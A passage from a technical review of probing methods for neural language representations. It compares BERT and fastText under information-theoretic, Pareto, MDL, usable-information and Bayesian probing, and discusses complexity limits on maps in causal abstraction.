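| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −4.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a sign that words are rarely ambiguous and that part of speech is a poor test of contextual representations. Where BERT did worse, the probes must be the cause. In Turkish, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. If BERT's vectors identify their words, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did.

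On dependency labels, which depend more on context, BERT beat fastText in every language. For English, the estimates are 4.03 bits of information for BERT and 3.48 for fastText, so BERT has about 16% more. It also leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty, less than half of fastText's 1.00. Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than a simple baseline, but that figure is the difference as a share of the label entropy.

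The headline result also depends on using fastText as the baseline, since the gains over one-hot codes reach 33.7%. The true gain over one-hot codes cannot be larger than the true gain over fastText, because a one-hot code identifies the word exactly and so holds at least as much information as any other type-level vector. Yet the estimated gain over one-hot codes is larger in every language and on both tasks.

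The Tamil part-of-speech results show how large the errors can be. The cross-entropy was 1.57 bits on one-hot codes and 0.47 on fastText, so the one-hot probe must have missed at least 1.10 bits. The training data had only 6,329 words, and a one-hot probe can only guess the tag of a word it has never seen. A fastText probe can apply what it learned about one word to others with the same ending. Much of the gain over one-hot codes therefore reflects how hard those codes are to learn from.

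### A gain where there is no added information

The estimate can also err in the other direction, when a probe seems to find extra information but the true gain is exactly zero. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They studied the routing signals of image classifiers, which are numbers that control how a network combines or skips parts of its computation. Researchers give a probe these signals along with the classifier's confidence to see whether the probe gets better at predicting when the classifier is right.

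Liang and colleagues made the true gain zero by replacing the labels that marked each answer as right or wrong, while keeping the real confidences and routing signals. They used half of the data to fit a formula that predicts correctness from confidence alone, then drew random labels for the other half using the formula's probabilities. The routing signals therefore add no information about these labels beyond what the confidence provides. Adding the signals still appeared to help an MLP probe in 308 of 600 comparisons, but never appeared to help a linear probe.

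The cause was the rule for choosing when to stop training. The software kept the version of each MLP with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used measures of how good the probabilities were, including cross-entropy. On average, the confidence-only probe reached its best accuracy after 18 rounds of training but its best cross-entropy after 56. For the probe with routing signals, the two points were close, at 37 and 42 rounds. The confidence-only baseline was therefore undertrained, and its larger KL divergence made the gain look positive. When Liang and colleagues reused the same training runs but selected by cross-entropy, the number of false gains fell from 50 out of 120 to zero. Pimentel and colleagues selected their probes by cross-entropy, so their results probably avoid this particular error.

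The corrected comparison was not very sensitive, though. When Liang and colleagues planted a real signal of about 0.007 bits, the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A permutation test, which reassigns the routing signals while roughly preserving their relation to the classifier's outputs, detected it in 11 of the 20 trials in one setting and 10 of the 20 in the other.

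A probe that is too simple can also produce a false gain, even with unlimited data. In Liang and colleagues' example, a variable O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a positive label is more likely at −1 and 1 than at 0. A linear probe on O can do no better than predict the same probability for every value. Adding O² as an input lowers its loss by about 0.04 bits, even though O determines O². A more expressive probe would not need the extra input, which supports Pimentel and colleagues' preference for expressive probes.

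### Present, extractable and used

Mutual information measures only whether information is present, not how easily a probe can extract it or whether the network uses it.

Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That is true of information about the input when the map is injective, but recovering it may be very hard. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

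Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position until the model produces a matching vector. It recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, but it needs the vector at every position. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to rebuild a text from a single vector. With BERT-large, the decoders recovered 40% of the tokens in 16-token texts and only 6% in 512-token texts. Badger concludes that such vectors contain little information about the input, but this refers to what a decoder can recover with limited computation. Badger also accepts that language models are almost certainly injective on any finite dataset.

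Information can be easy to extract and still have little effect on what the model does. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe applied to the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate.

Researchers have to change a model's internal states and watch its behavior to find out what it uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a linear probe for truthfulness on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They split the model's internal states into thousands of features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements,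 and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing the same numbers of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

However, the problem of complexity also arises with interventions. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by copying parts of its internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The test requires a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include injectivity, a sufficiently complex map can match *any* algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

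They also found such maps in practice. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Non-linear maps perfectly matched a proposed algorithm to untrained language models, which cannot do the task. But simpler maps became sufficient during training. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start, while one- and two-layer maps did so only later in training.

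## Measuring ease of extraction: Pareto probing and later proposals

If all contextual representations hold the same information about a sentence's tags, researchers need another way to compare them. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compare them by how accurate a probe can be at each level of complexity. The paper shares three authors with *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* but drops that paper's recommendation to use the best-performing probe regardless of size.

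Pareto probing considers both accuracy and simplicity because either criterion alone is misleading. If researchers look only at accuracy, a good enough probe will lead them to measure the sentence instead of the representation. Looking only at simplicity favors one-hot codes. Most words have one usual tag, so a very simple probe can do little better than recognize the word, and a one-hot code identifies the word as directly as possible.

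### Pareto optimality and hypervolume

A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both simpler and more accurate. To compare representations, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each one and plot the best accuracy reachable at each level of complexity. The area under this curve is the Pareto hypervolume.

For example, suppose complexity and accuracy both run from 0 to 1. Representation A has one probe with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6, and another with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 0.8. The best accuracy is 0 below complexity 0.2, 0.6 between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.8 from there on, so the hypervolume is

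0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58

Representation B has probes at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.9), which give

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.53

B has the most accurate probe, but A has the larger hypervolume because its probes reach good accuracy with less complexity. Adding a probe at (0.6, 0.7) to A would not change its hypervolume, since A already has a simpler and more accurate one. The hypervolume doesn't show where the curves cross, so *Pareto Probing* advises researchers to publish the curves as well.

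### Measures of complexity

The horizontal axis needs a measure of complexity, and *Pareto Probing* tries four. Two apply to linear probes, which multiply the vector by a matrix of weights:

- The rank of the matrix is the number of independent weighted sums that the probe takes from the vector. A probe of rank 1 reduces the whole vector to a single number and computes every tag's score from it.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. (The rank counts how many singular values are above zero.) During training, a penalty on the nuclear norm pushes the probe towards smaller weights.

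The other two work for any kind of probe and measure its capacity to memorize:

- In the label-shuffled measure, the researcher shuffles the labels across the training data, trains the probe on them and records its accuracy on that same data.
- The fully shuffled measure also scrambles the order of the words, so the probe cannot use real sentence structure to help it memorize.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also use random labels, but they give every occurrence of a word the same label and test the probe on new text. Here, different occurrences of a word can get different labels.

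### Results on tagging and parsing

The experiments cover Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, half with a limit on rank and half with a nuclear-norm penalty. They also trained 50 MLPs with up to five layers, and retrained each design on shuffled data to measure its complexity.

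The table gives the hypervolumes for part of speech. Only comparisons under the same measure are meaningful, because each measure has its own scale.

| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT | Nuclear norm: fastText | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Shuffled labels: BERT | Shuffled labels: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
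| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

BERT leads under all three measures only in English, and fastText only in Turkish. In the other three languages, the result depends on the measure. In Marathi, for instance, BERT is ahead by rank and nuclear norm but well behind with shuffled labels.

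Each measure also has its own bias. Multiplying every vector by ten lets a probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so the nuclear norm depends partly on the scale of the vectors. This particularly helps the one-hot codes because, as in the eleven-language experiment, they are really vectors that start out random and are trained along with the probe. They can grow while the probe's weights stay small, and the penalty does not count this training as complexity. Random vectors that stay fixed identify words just as well, yet their English hypervolume under the nuclear norm is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the one-hot codes. The one-hot codes therefore succeed with simple probes partly because of the setup.

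The label-shuffled measure favors type-level vectors for a different reason. If two occurrences of "love" have different shuffled labels, no probe can fit both from a single fastText vector. BERT gives the two occurrences different vectors, so a large enough probe can memorize both labels. The same MLP can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, which increases fastText's hypervolume.

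Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the tasks are too easy. A lookup table that gives each known word its most common tag in the training data, and each unknown word the most common tag overall, is 72% accurate in Marathi and 83 to 87% accurate in the other languages. A similar table for dependency labels is 58 to 68% accurate.

They therefore turn to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. The probe passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, then scores every possible pair. It is a standard parser without the component that normally reads the surrounding words, so any context must come from the vectors. These are the hypervolumes with shuffled labels:

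| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

BERT leads clearly in English, Basque and Finnish, and slightly in Turkish. It trails fastText in Marathi, probably because the training data is so small (about 3,000 words in the eleven-language experiment).

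The gap reflects syntax less clearly than Pimentel and colleagues suggest. With fastText vectors, this parser has no information about word order, so it must treat two occurrences of "the" in a sentence identically. BERT's vectors reflect position and neighboring words, which would help a parser even if BERT had learned no grammar. The comparison does not include an untrained transformer, which would have been a useful baseline.

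### Counting the cost of the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and complexity in a single number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice needs few bits for labels that it predicts well. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total is

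description length = bits for the labels, given the probe + bits for the probe

The first term is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. Voita and Titov account for the second in two ways. Their variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that can be imprecise take fewer bits. Their online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, and she and Bob train identical probes on them. She uses the probe to encode the next batch, and both retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until Bob has all the labels. The message is short if the probe learns from few examples.

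Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Part-of-speech code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
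| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels need a much longer code. They also need a larger probe. On layer 1, the variational code, which removes units that the probe does not need, cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real part-of-speech labels and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length also ranks ELMo's first layer above its second for part of speech, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. The ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

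The single number still depends on the researcher's assumptions and the amount of data. *Pareto Probing* objects that the number of bits needed to encode the weights depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely, and that one could choose this assumption to favor a particular probe. The bits for the labels grow in proportion to the number of examples, so a complex probe may save too few of them to offset the bits for its weights on a small dataset, but enough on a large one.

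### Usable information and conditional probing

Another approach changes the definition of information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats a weak probe's extra loss as an error in estimating mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and asks how much the best of them can learn. Write H_V(T | R) for the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach with the representation R, and H_V(T) for the lowest without it. The usable information, or V-information, is

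I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and processing can add usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example in *Conditional probing* of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version because mutual information doesn't account for the difficulty of decryption. BERT similarly makes a sentence's properties easier to predict. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing is meaningful but that its goal is not to estimate mutual information.

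They also change how researchers compare a representation with a baseline. The gain subtracts the result of one probe on the baseline from that of another on the full representation. Suppose a representation stores only the tags of words used in an unusual way. It would do worse than a type-level vector, which handles the many ordinary cases, so its gain would be negative even though it holds something the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives one probe the baseline B and the other both B and R:

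I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

A linear probe with access to both the baseline and the representation R can give R zero weight, so the true value is never negative. Adding the baseline to the probe's input doesn't change the mutual information if the baseline is a function of R. It does matter for usable information, because a limited probe may be unable to recover the baseline from R.

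Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo with linear probes, using ELMo's context-free layer as the baseline. With ordinary subtraction, the first layer adds 0.20 bits about detailed part-of-speech tags and the second adds 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures are 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the first layer's apparent advantage came from information already in the context-free layer, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. The apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, was limited to information already available in the word vectors.

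Someone still has to choose the family V, and Hewitt and colleagues do not say which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses this approach to distinguish the total information in a representation from what a given model can extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply similar reasoning to training data. Their measure, epiplexity, is how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset. One rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, which resembles how Voita and Titov use their online code to estimate the number of bits needed to describe the probe.

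### Limiting the data or copying the network's own parts

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the number of labeled examples instead of the probe. Their Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in loss that a representation gives to a learner who has seen N examples:

I_N(R → T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T | R)

Both terms are cross-entropies on the true distribution of text. The value starts at zero when there are no examples and can become negative if the representation makes the learner's predictions worse. With unlimited data, it approaches the mutual information if the learner's model can represent the true probabilities. The faster the value rises as examples are added, the easier the information is to extract.

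In each of four languages, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the full treebank. In English part-of-speech tagging, random vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it as the data grew, as one would expect if both identify the word. On dependency labels, fastText helped even when data was scarce, but BERT and similar models did worse than no representation at all because the probe overfitted their long vectors. This supports the explanation that BERT's poor Marathi results came from a shortage of data. Pimentel and Cotterell also disagree with the claim in *Pareto Probing* that researchers need harder tasks, since even part-of-speech tagging is hard with few examples.

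A network's own design may offer a less arbitrary limit on the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that will receive the representation. They chose the attention head, which a transformer uses to combine information from different words. For each word, the head compares vectors and assigns a weight to every word in the sentence. The probe is a new attention head of the same size, trained to make its weights match the dependency tree.

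Using a deep network, they estimate that an English sentence has 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, about 90% of that estimate, and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained transformer, so training does make syntax easier to extract. The parsing experiment in *Pareto Probing* lacked this untrained baseline.

The principle describes what an attention head *could* extract, not necessarily what BERT's heads do extract. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's actual heads, none of the heads closely resembled a syntax tree. However, several heads may each capture part of the syntax.

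### The same problem in causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm, using a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. Researchers have to decide how complex this map may be, just as they do with a probe. The strictest option gives each variable its own set of neurons, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as typically too strong an assumption for deep networks. Linear maps are the usual compromise. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network rests on five assumptions:

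1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Every layer is injective.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem does not cover the 100% match with untrained language models on the name-completion task, because those networks could not do the task. The map must have supplied much of the solution, as a complex probe can.

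More complex maps can also erase differences between layers. In another task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that compares each pair separately fits the early layers much better than the third when the maps are linear, but fits all of them almost perfectly when the maps are non-linear.

Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map in the proof relies on perfect knowledge of the network and its states, which they describe as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. For one algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, even their non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. In the names task, the maps worked on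 new sentences but failed on names absent from the training data.

They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers may have to weigh accuracy against complexity, as in Pareto probing.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that even a very complex map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map allows precise control of the network's behavior. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, the same method should work for arrows. A map that fits familiar names but fails on unfamiliar ones does not meet this standard.
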